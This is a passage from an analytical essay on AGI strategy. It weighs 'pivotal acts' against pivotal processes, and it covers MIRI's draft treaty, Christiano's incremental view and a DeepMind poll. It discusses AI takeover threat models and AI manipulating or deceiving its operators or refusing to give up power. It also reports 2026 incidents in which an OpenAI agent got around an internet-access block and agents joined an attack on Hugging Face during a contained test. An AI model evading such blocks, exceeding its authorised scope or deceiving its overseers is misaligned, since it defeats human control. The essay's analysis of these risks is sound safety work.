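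Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of emitters can use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory built it all and imposed it on everyone, but a process if one group of companies designed the emitters and various countries installed them on their own territory. Critch asked readers to assume that the system as described would be enough, without claiming that it would, so that they could compare the two ways of creating it.

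He thinks the process is safer because it can change the world piece by piece rather than all at once. He also thinks it is easier, despite the enormous coordination it requires, because nobody has to hide a plan that would alarm everyone who heard about it.

### The cost of intending to act alone

Critch's other argument is that a laboratory does harm merely by planning a unilateral act, even if it never carries one out.

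Some of the harm occurs inside the laboratory, which has to hire people willing to break into other companies' property and ignore national borders. Such people will get along badly with outsiders, and as the staff grows they will start to distrust each other. A chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might leave with the AGI on a thumb drive and use it against the company for what they saw as the greater good. Once the team has a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

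The rest of the harm comes from how others respond. Rivals who learn that a laboratory intends to burn their chips will fear that the attack could go wrong and kill them. This gives them a reason to get to AGI first, even if they have to cut corners on safety. That shortens the laboratory's lead and makes the plan less likely to succeed. States might respond even more strongly, since destroying computers in another country looks a lot like an act of war.

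Critch also sees a gap in the usual argument for acting alone. He accepts that AGI could cause extinction and that the world can't let careless projects continue, but he argues that this doesn't mean the first laboratory to develop AGI must stop them itself. Long before it has AGI, the laboratory will probably have other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who didn't believe in them and who can then help bring in regulation. He supports humanity having ways to destroy runaway hardware in an emergency, as long as someone other than AGI developers plans and builds them.

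### Is the immune system any less frightening?

Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused to be monitored. He also asked whether the plan included killing political leaders with drones. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that these things are scary, and that a plan can sound gentler just because its author has left out the details. One commenter wondered whether *any* practical route to a pivotal outcome includes steps that are politically unacceptable today.

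The immune system also has a technical problem. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* who works on hardware and software systems worried that it would fail even without being hacked, because nobody knows what a rogue AI looks like from outside. The commenter was less worried about hacking, arguing that people overrate it and that engineers can make such a monitor quite hard to break into. For example, the machines that inspect internet traffic could send the central computer only short encrypted alerts in a fixed format, and humans could review each alert before anyone fired a pulse.

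Even a very small error rate could be dangerous. Suppose the system checks a billion computers every day and wrongly flags one in a billion, which gives 365 false alarms a year. If one real rogue AI appears per year and the system catches it, more than 99% of the alarms are still false, and each false alarm could lead to the destruction of a data centre, possibly in a nuclear-armed country. A detector that flagged computers less readily would miss more rogue AIs. Another participant in the discussion added that the detector would need constant updates as AI changed, and that every update would give an attacker another way to compromise it.

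Critch can fairly answer that these objections apply only to one example, which he had already called incomplete. But he gave no other, so it is hard to tell whether a more acceptable one exists.

A longer reply defended the search for acts. It welcomed processes as an additional option and agreed that melting GPUs is needlessly dangerous, but it favoured looking for acts that are less destructive and easier to align, such as the fast uploads who monitor AGI projects. It objected to treating the whole subject as shameful. If a pivotal act turns out to be necessary after all, the reply argued, humanity will be better off if people have discussed the subject openly for decades than if a laboratory has to improvise an act in the last few months.

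The same author distinguished two meanings of "safer", which are causing less harm oneself and reducing harm overall. In early 2020, US regulators blocked many Covid tests. This reduced the harm those tests could do, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a laboratory that renounces pivotal acts is less likely to be the one that destroys the world, but the world may be more likely to end anyway.

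The reply also warned that plans with many actors have more points of failure. How much this matters depends on how many of the actors a plan needs. Suppose ten countries each have an independent 90% chance of doing their share. A plan that needs all ten works 35% of the time, while a plan that needs any six works more than 99% of the time. Securing the internet is closer to the plan that needs six, since every secure network gives a rogue AI fewer places to go. The emitters are closer to the plan that needs all ten, because a rogue AI can run in any country that didn't install them.

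The underlying disagreement is about the odds. One participant, a critic of pivotal acts, put the chance that a planned one would be the solution at about 2 to 5%, while their defender thought most of humanity's hope lay in planned pivotal acts. Critch's points about fear and recruitment seem hard to dismiss even for someone who sides with the defender, because a laboratory would face those problems years before it knew whether the act was necessary.

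### The act that needs no AGI

Yudkowsky's argument that no weak pivotal act exists has an easily missed premise. He is looking for an act that would both stop every other AGI and be something people can't do now. He says they can't do it because they face about equally capable actors who don't want to be stopped, so they have to resort to an AI that can.

An international agreement to halt AGI development would be an exception. If the main governments wanted it, nobody would have to outwit them, and the work would consist of inspections and law enforcement, which humans already know how to do. A halt would also pass the test of danger from AI, because it doesn't use one. But the governments may never want it. The case for running a dangerous AGI at all depends on the world's other chances of survival being poor, and a halt is probably the largest of those chances.

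MIRI has aimed for a halt since 2024. It hasn't withdrawn the argument that whoever has AGI first must use it for something pivotal, which is still in the list on its website, but people who used to defend AI-enabled acts now favour a halt too. One of them thinks alignment is too hard for humanity to rely on an aligned AI to prevent its extinction, and would rather stop AI and enhance humans first. Another participant suggested keeping less consensual options in reserve in case that failed. The reply was that by the time anyone was sure it had failed, it would probably be too late to prepare anything else.

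In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition with these main rules:

- Nobody may train an AI with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ are allowed under supervision. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, twenty times the limit.
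- Owners must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a facility that inspectors can monitor.
- Research that brings superintelligence closer, or that makes the treaty harder to verify, is illegal.
- People can go on using existing AI that is safe.

The figure of 16 chips makes sense given the training limit of 10²⁴ operations. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 16 of them running perfectly would need about two years to reach that limit. Someone hiding a small cluster would therefore make slow progress. The ban on research is meant to address the fact that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a dangerous AGI needs, which destroying the world's chips would not prevent.

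The drafters thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it immediately, but that further progress in AI could weaken it. They acknowledged that the political will for it didn't exist yet.

Yudkowsky's questions to Critch also apply to this plan, because somebody has to monitor the chips and somebody has to decide what to do about a country that refuses. Yudkowsky gave his answer openly in *Time* magazine in March 2023, writing that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. A halt is thus a pivotal process in Critch's sense, with many states each doing a part, and it includes the kind of step Yudkowsky said such a process would need. But the threat would come from governments acting under a treaty, which makes it less likely to set off a race than if it came from a private company.

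### Who is restrained in late 2026

As of early October 2026, no treaty of this kind is in force, and the two governments that would have to lead it have only agreed to talk. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange is due by November, and neither side has to stop or slow anything in the meantime.

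Four days later, Trump and six companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Auditors might make a careless developer somewhat more careful, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company could ignore them without legal penalty under it. Trump had said a few days earlier that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

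Appeals from within the industry have no legal force either. These include the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* and *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. The other two steps, which come closer to a halt, need the agreement of others.

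The restraint with the most immediate effect is self-imposed. In September, after one of its agents got around a block on internet access during training, OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models, along with tests and uses in which they operate tools. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. This pause stops real work, but only at OpenAI, and OpenAI will decide when its safeguards are good enough to resume. Companies can also abandon such commitments, as Anthropic did in February when it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

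The year has also been an unplanned test of Critch's prediction that surprising capabilities would win over influential outsiders. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what was supposed to be a contained test. Within three months, this unusually vivid demonstration had prompted a Senate inquiry, and the two most powerful governments had started to talk about AI incidents. That is faster than many people would have guessed in 2022, but in October 2026 a developer outside OpenAI could still train a more dangerous model.

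## Whether any candidate passes both tests

The candidates differ widely in what they require of an AI and in how well they would stop a careless developer.

| Candidate | What the AI must do | Why it might suffice | Why it might not | Main danger | Who defends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving chosen theorems | Find proofs that a simple program can check | Someone may yet name a theorem the world needs | Nobody has named one | Very small if the AI stays boxed | Nobody, as a sufficient act |
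| Plans with proofs about the world | Help model the world and search for a policy | The policy could prevent disaster for decades | Nobody has built a good enough model | Reality may lie outside the models | davidad, in 2022 |
| Melting all GPUs | Invent molecular machines and run them in the open | Nobody can train an AGI without chips | New factories and better algorithms bring AGI back | The machines could kill everyone | Nobody; Yudkowsky uses it as an illustration |
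| AI Nanny | Watch and govern the world | It keeps watching for new projects | Its term may end too early | It may refuse to give up power | Goertzel |
| Uploading researchers | Design a brain scanner and very fast computers | Researchers get thousands of years | Their research may still fail, or start too late | The AI could also design weapons | Yudkowsky, as an example |
| Enhancing researchers | Specialised biotechnology | Smarter people may notice their own mistakes | It takes decades | Little from the AI; some from enhanced people | Yudkowsky and Soares, during a halt |
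| Automating alignment research | Match top experts, including on deception | Each AI helps align the next | Rivals speed up too | People may believe wrong or sabotaged results | Leike, Carlsmith, OpenAI |
| Persuading the world to stop | Win over nearly everyone in charge | Nobody would be left to build AGI | The effect fades, and rivals have AI too | It could manipulate its operators | One defender of pivotal acts, for an AI that is already aligned |
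| AI immune system | Secure the internet and detect rogue AI | Rogue AI would have nowhere to run | Countries can refuse to join | False alarms in nuclear-armed states | Critch, as an example |
| Agreed halt | Nothing | Inspectors can monitor chips | Governments may never agree | Conflict over enforcement | MIRI |

No candidate in the table combines a convincing case for sufficiency with an AI that would be harmless if its goals were wrong. Enhancing researchers comes close to passing the danger test but is too slow, and the halt needs no AI but depends on governments that haven't agreed to it. Yudkowsky thinks further searching won't find a candidate that passes both tests, because no weak pivotal act exists.

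### Four premises

He gives his reasons in *AGI Ruin*, which is also on MIRI's website. His argument has four premises:

1. It takes a lot of power to prevent every other AGI from coming into existence.
2. People can't do it now, because the others don't want them to and are about equally capable.
3. So the AI has to do something that people couldn't work out for themselves and weren't close to working out.
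4. An AI that can do this isn't safe by virtue of being weak.

If all four are true, there is no weak pivotal act, so anyone who believes in one has to reject a premise.

One developer would clearly need a lot of power to stop everyone else against their will. A company that wanted to close a laboratory in China without the Chinese government's consent would need some kind of military advantage over China. Stopping rivals takes much less power if they agree to stop. Keeping the most careless developers a few years behind the careful ones is also easier than preventing every other AGI, though it may not be sufficient.

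The claim that people can't do it now is an observation about the present, and Yudkowsky put it more cautiously in his debate with Ngo. He said there that no such act seems possible for humans without AGI, "so far as I can tell". One sympathetic reader of *AGI Ruin* was less sure, pointing out that human thinking isn't exactly safe either and that there is no particular reason why humans couldn't do something pivotal with it.

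It doesn't follow that the AI must do something people couldn't work out, because sometimes people know how to do a task but don't have enough workers. Suppose that securing the internet means checking ten million programs, and that an expert needs a month for each. People can't do that much work, which would take one expert more than 800,000 years, but an AI could do it without having a single idea that its makers wouldn't understand. The persuaders that beat champion debaters mostly by writing more are a real example. So the premise isn't true of every task, but this doesn't supply a weak pivotal act, because a careless developer can still train an AGI on a perfectly secure computer.

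### Useful before it is dangerous

Many machines with superhuman abilities are harmless, so superhuman ability alone doesn't make a system dangerous. A chess program beats every grandmaster, for example, and AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes of proteins far better than a biologist could by hand. One participant in a discussion of Yudkowsky's and Ngo's views explained that a chess program is safe because its programmers can describe the whole game and confine its search to it. A more general AI told to be the best at chess might realise that it could gather resources or get rid of its opponents.

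Another participant tried to locate the point where a task becomes dangerous. A special-purpose program might start a billion-dollar company by trading shares very well. But if the company has to sell a real product in an industry full of competitors, the AI has to outwit people, and an AI that can do that is close to realising that it could outwit its makers. The participant added that an AI might see the advantage of betraying people and still be too weak to win. Some badly aligned systems would then be survivable, and Yudkowsky's argument works only if every sufficient act requires a more capable system than these.

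A reader of *AGI Ruin* proposed asking a boxed language model for a textbook on alignment, as good as ten mathematicians of Terence Tao's calibre could write in 20 years. Current experts would check it. People would then reset the model and ask again, so that they could compare several textbooks, each written without access to the others. The reader thought that ten Taos could probably solve alignment but would find it much harder to hide a fatal error in every textbook. Humans evolved to resist deception but not to do mathematics, so an AI that improved evenly at everything should beat people at mathematics long before it beat them at deception.

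Others in the discussion doubted that the range exists:

- An AI that can design working nanotechnology is probably also superhuman at hacking, and it can build models of its operators. Persuading them to let it out seems much easier than solving alignment.
- Most of the work in alignment doesn't consist of hard proofs. It means puzzling over how agents behave when they build other agents, so the AI has to understand agents and deception.
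- The textbook has to describe a system that nobody can hack. An AI that thinks about security at that level may be good at deceiving people too.
- Plenty of people fall for unsubtle manipulation every day, whatever they evolved to do.

The proposal's defenders answered that skill at computer security doesn't imply social skill, and that it is hard to deceive someone who can reset the AI's memory and look inside it. One of them thought people could perhaps build an AI that is superhuman at nanotechnology but no better than a human at the other dangerous tasks. A critic agreed, but thought this would require shaping what the AI learns as well as confining it.

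Ngo makes a more general version of this case. He argued in the debate that evolution optimised human brains very little for science and much more for things like taking over the tribe, so an AI as good at science as Einstein should be easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. In a later discussion, he compared this with asking whether the first animals to take over the world would already have solved the Riemann hypothesis. Humans hadn't, because their intelligence is general but better suited to building civilisations than to mathematics. Ngo hopes AI will be the other way round, with the first system able to do a pivotal task being comparatively bad at takeover. Someone objected that the Riemann hypothesis may have remained unsolved because few people were interested in it, in which case the lack of a solution isn't evidence about human ability.

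Suppose a pivotal task requires a science score of 80, and an AI becomes dangerous at a takeover score of 50 (both numbers are invented). If the AI's takeover score always equals its science score, it becomes dangerous well before it can do the task. If its takeover score is half its science score, it can do the task with a takeover score of 40, below the danger threshold. Ngo accepts that a strong enough system can take over even if takeover is what it does worst. His hope depends on how large the imbalance between the two abilities is and how much scientific ability a sufficient act requires.

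Yudkowsky agreed "in a certain broad sense" that the science is easier to get than the takeover. But he said that people will overestimate how much easier it is until they know what the two have in common, which he admitted he hadn't had much luck explaining. He thought an AGI with the abilities of a "village idiot", trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

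Yudkowsky described an imaginary case in which a weak AI would be enough. In it, aliens promise to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. He thought that a shallow system with a huge memory of proof patterns might find the proof without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He told Ngo that if a theorem prover could perform a pivotal act in the real world, that would "immediately trump everything else" as a line of research. So he doesn't think the nature of intelligence rules out a weak pivotal act, and his objection in this case is that no such bargain is available.

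The AI systems of 2026 partly support each of them. They do a lot of useful mathematics and programming without having tried to take over the world, as Ngo would expect. But OpenAI's Astra acquired worrying hacking abilities along with its useful abilities.

### What the failed search is worth

Besides the four premises, Yudkowsky offers some evidence from experience. He writes on MIRI's website that nobody knows of a weak pivotal act, "and not for want of people looking for them". The premises already give a reason to expect that a search would find nothing, so the search matters most to someone who doubts one of them. How much it counts as evidence depends on how thorough it was and whether the searchers would have reported a success.

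The published record of the search is thin. *AGI Ruin* doesn't say who looked, for how long, or which acts they rejected and why. Arbital has entries on several candidates, with comments. MIRI didn't list the technologies it had in mind in 2017. In 2022, one reader was surprised to find so little discussion of something so central to the strategy, and suggested a long document on the strengths and weaknesses of the 20 most common proposals. Because some proposals might be dangerous or embarrass the field, the reader also suggested a confidential essay contest whose judges would publish only the harmless entries.

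Yudkowsky mentioned an unpublished candidate of his own, which he called "the least difficult pivotal act I can currently see". Someone asked whether he planned to tell the people who could use it, and whether it had political problems like those of melting GPUs. Yudkowsky conceded that he didn't see how anyone would realistically get into a position to perform such an act today, even if alignment were solved. He found it easier to imagine Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, forming an isolated team or making an emergency pact with Singapore.

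The questioner doubted that Singapore would be strong enough, because it would have just destroyed a lot of other people's property and larger governments would be very tempted to seize the AGI and its makers. The reply was that Singapore is a less attractive target for threats if it has an ally that can find and melt arbitrary objects. The questioner also worried that somebody might miraculously solve alignment and the world might still end because nobody had worked on the political half of the problem.

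Yudkowsky says the AI in his private candidate would also need aligning, so it isn't a weak pivotal act. Other people may also be withholding ideas. The sympathetic reader who thought humans might manage something pivotal said they wouldn't publish an idea they expected to work, so they didn't treat the lack of public candidates as strong evidence that none exist.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Let p be the chance, before any search, that a weak pivotal act exists, and let f be the chance that people would have found and published it if it did. After a search that publishes nothing, the chance that one exists is

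p(1 − f) / (1 − pf).

If p is 0.3 and f is 0.9, the chance drops to about 4%. If f is only 0.2, because few people looked and some wouldn't have told anyone what they found, it drops only to about 26%. A reader who trusts Yudkowsky to report his private search honestly can use a higher f, while other readers have to rely more on the premises.

### Many ordinary contributions

Christiano rejects the idea that any one act has to be decisive. His June 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls the notion of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AI can shorten the dangerous period in several ordinary ways. It can advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and use up the "free energy" on which an unaligned AI might otherwise grow explosively. "Free energy" presumably means things like badly protected computers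 and easy ways to make money.

He expects AI to be very useful before it is catastrophically dangerous. At first, AI systems will make small contributions by generating ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes. He argues that by the time they can double the pace of AI research, they can also greatly speed up alignment research. He expects developers to train early systems on smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combine them in large projects that begin with many humans and become increasingly automated. He doesn't expect anyone to train a single system on safe problems and then have it invent nanotechnology on its own. Because developers keep training AI to do impressive things, he also expects to see slightly less impressive systems before one that can build molecular machines.

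Christiano's other objection is political. Many of the acts Yudkowsky discusses would give one laboratory overwhelming force to use for something limited, such as restricting powerful computers. But the same force would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, and governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over covertly and how strongly states would respond. Preferring this route to ordinary policy work takes extreme confidence about how governments behave. Successfully restricting computers by normal means would be historically unusual, but Christiano gives it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gives human survival.

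He agrees with Yudkowsky that a ban on powerful AI is a difficult policy problem, and that the world may respond to the risk in a totally unproductive way. In 2019, he gave humanity even odds of rising to the challenge, and Covid made him more pessimistic. They disagree about whether partial measures can together reduce the risk meaningfully.

A simple invented model shows how small projects could add up. Suppose the world has a 10% chance of being destroyed in each of ten years, which gives it a 35% chance of surviving all ten. Ten separate projects each cut the remaining yearly risk by 15%. One project alone raises the chance of survival to 41%, too small a gain to call pivotal. All ten together reduce the yearly risk to about 2% and raise the chance of survival to 82%.

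MIRI's answer also fits the model. If the danger lasts 100 years instead of ten, a yearly risk of 2% leaves only about a 14% chance of survival. Reducing the risk isn't enough unless something eventually ends it. Christiano's argument works only if the improvements continue until the risk is close to zero, or if the period of danger ends for some other reason. He could reply that aligned AI will get stronger, so its later contributions will be larger than its early ones.

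Yudkowsky also doubts that people would learn enough along the way. He argues that many problems of a superintelligence won't appear in systems weak enough to be safe. If deliberate deception appears about midway among the problems, then about half of them first appear after the AI has started deceiving people. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception in advance by creating it on purpose in weaker systems. They die if they fail to solve it, but otherwise they can go on to study the rest. He agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before it.

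According to one later commenter, the two camps divide over whether people have to foresee the main alignment problems or can mostly find them by running into them. If foresight is necessary, civilisation will probably handle the problems badly and may need a decisive act, whereas ordinary institutions have a better chance if people can mostly learn of the problems as they arise.

### Doubts about a single act

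Jan Kulveit, the critic who wanted to retire the term "pivotal act", objects to how the search divides up the problem. He calls it a wrong-way reduction, meaning that it replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that turns out to be harder. Brainstorming about nanobots appeals to people because it gives them something clear to think about. To show how odd the idea is, he challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

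Kulveit prefers to think about forces that steer AI development, such as profits, culture and useful theory. He thinks such forces could become strong enough without any event that people recognise as important at the time. He accepts that heroic acts sometimes work. Armed police could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor safely, but nobody makes nuclear power safe that way.

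His criticism also applies to the two tests. He complains that people on Yudkowsky's side keep turning continuous quantities into categories. They first separate pivotal acts from other acts, then strong AI systems that can perform pivotal acts from weak ones that can't, and then safety tools that work on strong systems from those that don't. A "weak pivotal act" has to meet two such cutoffs. If both are really differences of degree, the claim that no act meets both is less informative than it sounds, because it leaves out acts that nearly suffice and need only a slightly dangerous AI. Several of these together might be worth more than a single act that meets the definition.

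Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who defended the term in that exchange, thought concrete acts only seem harder than the original problem because being specific makes the difficulty easier to see. People who stay vague can avoid unpleasant trade-offs and feel more hopeful, but he doubted that careful reasoning supports that hope. He expected humanity to die unless it uses some new technology to stop AGI from spreading, and he put little hope in slow improvement without any important positive events.

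Bensinger's demand for detail is fair, and the proposal for steering forces is hard to test because Kulveit doesn't say how strong they have to be. But specific plans aren't automatically more realistic. Melting the world's GPUs is a very specific plan, and even Yudkowsky doesn't think anyone should try it.

### Safe first and sufficient later

The minimality principle requires the first AGI to be sufficient, but one commenter strongly disagreed. The commenter defined a minimal AGI as one that people can meaningfully align and that poses as little danger as possible, "full stop". In the commenter's view, such an AGI would be useful even if it left the world in danger, because its makers would learn how to build a stronger one.

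In the commenter's view, a plan to perform a pivotal act and then switch off the AGI can fail in several ways. The AGI may not shut down soon enough and may destroy the world. If it does shut down, everyone is angry, and the race resumes with more hostility. To prevent that, the AGI's makers may turn it on again and end up as tyrants, because nobody accepts their right to rule. Everyone who dislikes the plan also has a reason to make their own project faster and more aggressive, as Critch also argues. The commenter objected only to acts that their planners won't describe in public, not to an aligned AI gradually gaining control by means that people consider legitimate.

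Another participant in the discussion worried that the public might come to think "alignment" means building an AI that ignores everyone and takes over the world. An aligned AI ordered to perform a pivotal act would also have to take enormous risks, which makes alignment look like the opposite of safety.

Yudkowsky's objection to stopping at a weak system doesn't quite apply here, because the commenter's weak system is only a first step. But a rival may build a lethal AGI during that step, so it is worth taking only if its lessons justify the delay.

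In the earlier example, uploading researchers at once gave a 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 chance of survival if nothing else could save the world. A developer could first build a harmless system with a 0.99 chance of staying safe, and learn enough from it to raise the uploading AGI's chance from 0.3 to 0.5. If t is the chance that no rival destroys the world in the meantime, the chance of survival is 0.99 × t × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 0.3 × t. Waiting is better if t exceeds about 0.61. A developer with a two-year lead might be that confident, while one with a seven-week lead probably wouldn't be.

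The two sides may disagree less than it seems. Yudkowsky favours learning what people can from weak systems before the first critical try. But he doesn't think they can put off sufficiency indefinitely, and he expects that they can't learn the most important lessons from systems weak enough for them to survive.

### What DeepMind's alignment team thought

Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated the claims in *AGI Ruin* in a poll that they published in August 2022, three months before their collection of posts, Vika's *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022). Between three and five of them explained their ratings of the claims that matter most here, and those ratings split as follows:

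| Claim | Agree or mostly agree | Unclear | Disagree or mostly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world can't just decide not to build AGI | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Building a very weak system isn't enough | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Somebody has to perform a pivotal act | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| No weak pivotal act exists | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| An AI that performs a pivotal act must be able to kill everyone | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Nobody can train an AI on cheap, safe tasks and then use it to save the world | 1 | 1 | 1 |

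Three people agreed that no weak pivotal act exists, but each qualified their agreement. One agreed if the act has to be a discrete, powerful, game-changing move, another if it has to prevent any other AGI from coming into existence, and the third with caveats about cooperation. The one who disagreed thought there may be technical solutions that don't need a highly agentic AI, or any AI. So even people who rejected Yudkowsky's strategy mostly accepted his claim that no weak pivotal act exists, provided that "pivotal act" is defined his way.

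The team listed the need for a pivotal act among the claims it disagreed with most. Its members thought somebody had to end the acute risk period, but they didn't think a few people had to do it in one move. The sharpest critic would rather use an AGI to explain the risks, help write better regulation or improve alignment. This person thought that a tiny group wants to build a dangerous AGI and the vast majority would support not building it, which is the reverse of Yudkowsky's picture of a tiny group that has to save the world.

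Eight people at one company that builds AI are a small and unusual sample, and they gave their own opinions, not DeepMind's. The poll also didn't separate agreement with a statement from agreement about how much it matters, and the team later wished it had.

Victoria Krakovna, who ran the poll, wrote in a later review that she had hoped other groups would repeat it, but that none seemed to have. She expected her colleagues' opinions to be about the same or further from Yudkowsky's, but she hadn't asked them again. Governments had started to take AGI more seriously by then, which made her somewhat more hopeful about cooperation. She also thought AI's ability to deceive was lagging a bit behind its usefulness for alignment, though she warned that this could change. A researcher who later surveyed AI experts on related questions noted that nobody had good data on which AI safety arguments experts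 find most plausible.

### The world's other chances

Many of these disagreements are really about how likely the world is to survive without a decisive act. In the earlier invented example, b is the chance that the world survives some other way if the AI stays safe but its act falls short. The table gives the chance of survival for more values of b.

| Act | s | q | b = 0 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.8 |
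|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof machine | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Uploading researchers | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Destroying chips | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At 0.5, well above the break-even point of about 0.2, a developer who runs the nearly useless proof machine is about twice as likely to survive as one who tries uploading. Two people can agree on how dangerous each AI is and how well each act works, and still choose opposite plans.

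Christiano's b is far above the break-even point. In a 2022 comment, he put the risk that humanity loses control through misaligned AI at "more like 20% than 99.99%". That corresponds to a b of very roughly 0.8, if his estimate doesn't depend on anyone performing a pivotal act. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019) records some of his reasons. He sees several "saving throws", meaning that if one thing turns out badly, something else can still go well enough to prevent a catastrophe. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind has given another reason for a high b. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he expected the first automated AI researchers to be expensive and inefficient. This implies that years rather than months will pass between the first automation of AI research and a full explosion, which would give other people more time to act.

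Yudkowsky's b is close to zero, and at that level the proof machine is worthless and even a very risky act looks attractive.

The dispute isn't only about b, because a safer AI would make an act worthwhile for optimists too. Running an act gives a better chance than leaving the AGI switched off if

b < sq / (1 − s + sq).

For uploading with an s of 0.3, the limit is about 0.2. If developers could raise s to 0.95, the limit would rise to about 0.92, which is above even Christiano's b. So progress in alignment should bring the two sides closer to agreement on whether to run an AGI for uploading. But most of them expect the first AGI to arrive before anyone can honestly claim an s of 0.95.

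The formula also treats b as fixed, but Critch argues that merely planning an act lowers b by making rivals race. Suppose b is 0.5, and a developer plans an act with an s of 0.7 and a q of 0.6 but has only a one in ten chance of performing it. If planning leaves b unchanged, survival rises from 0.50 to 0.51. If planning lowers b to 0.4, survival falls to about 0.41, so the plan does harm even though the act itself would have been worth performing. Someone with Yudkowsky's outlook has much less to lose, because if b is 0.02 and planning lowers it by the same proportion, to 0.016, survival still rises from 0.02 to nearly 0.06.
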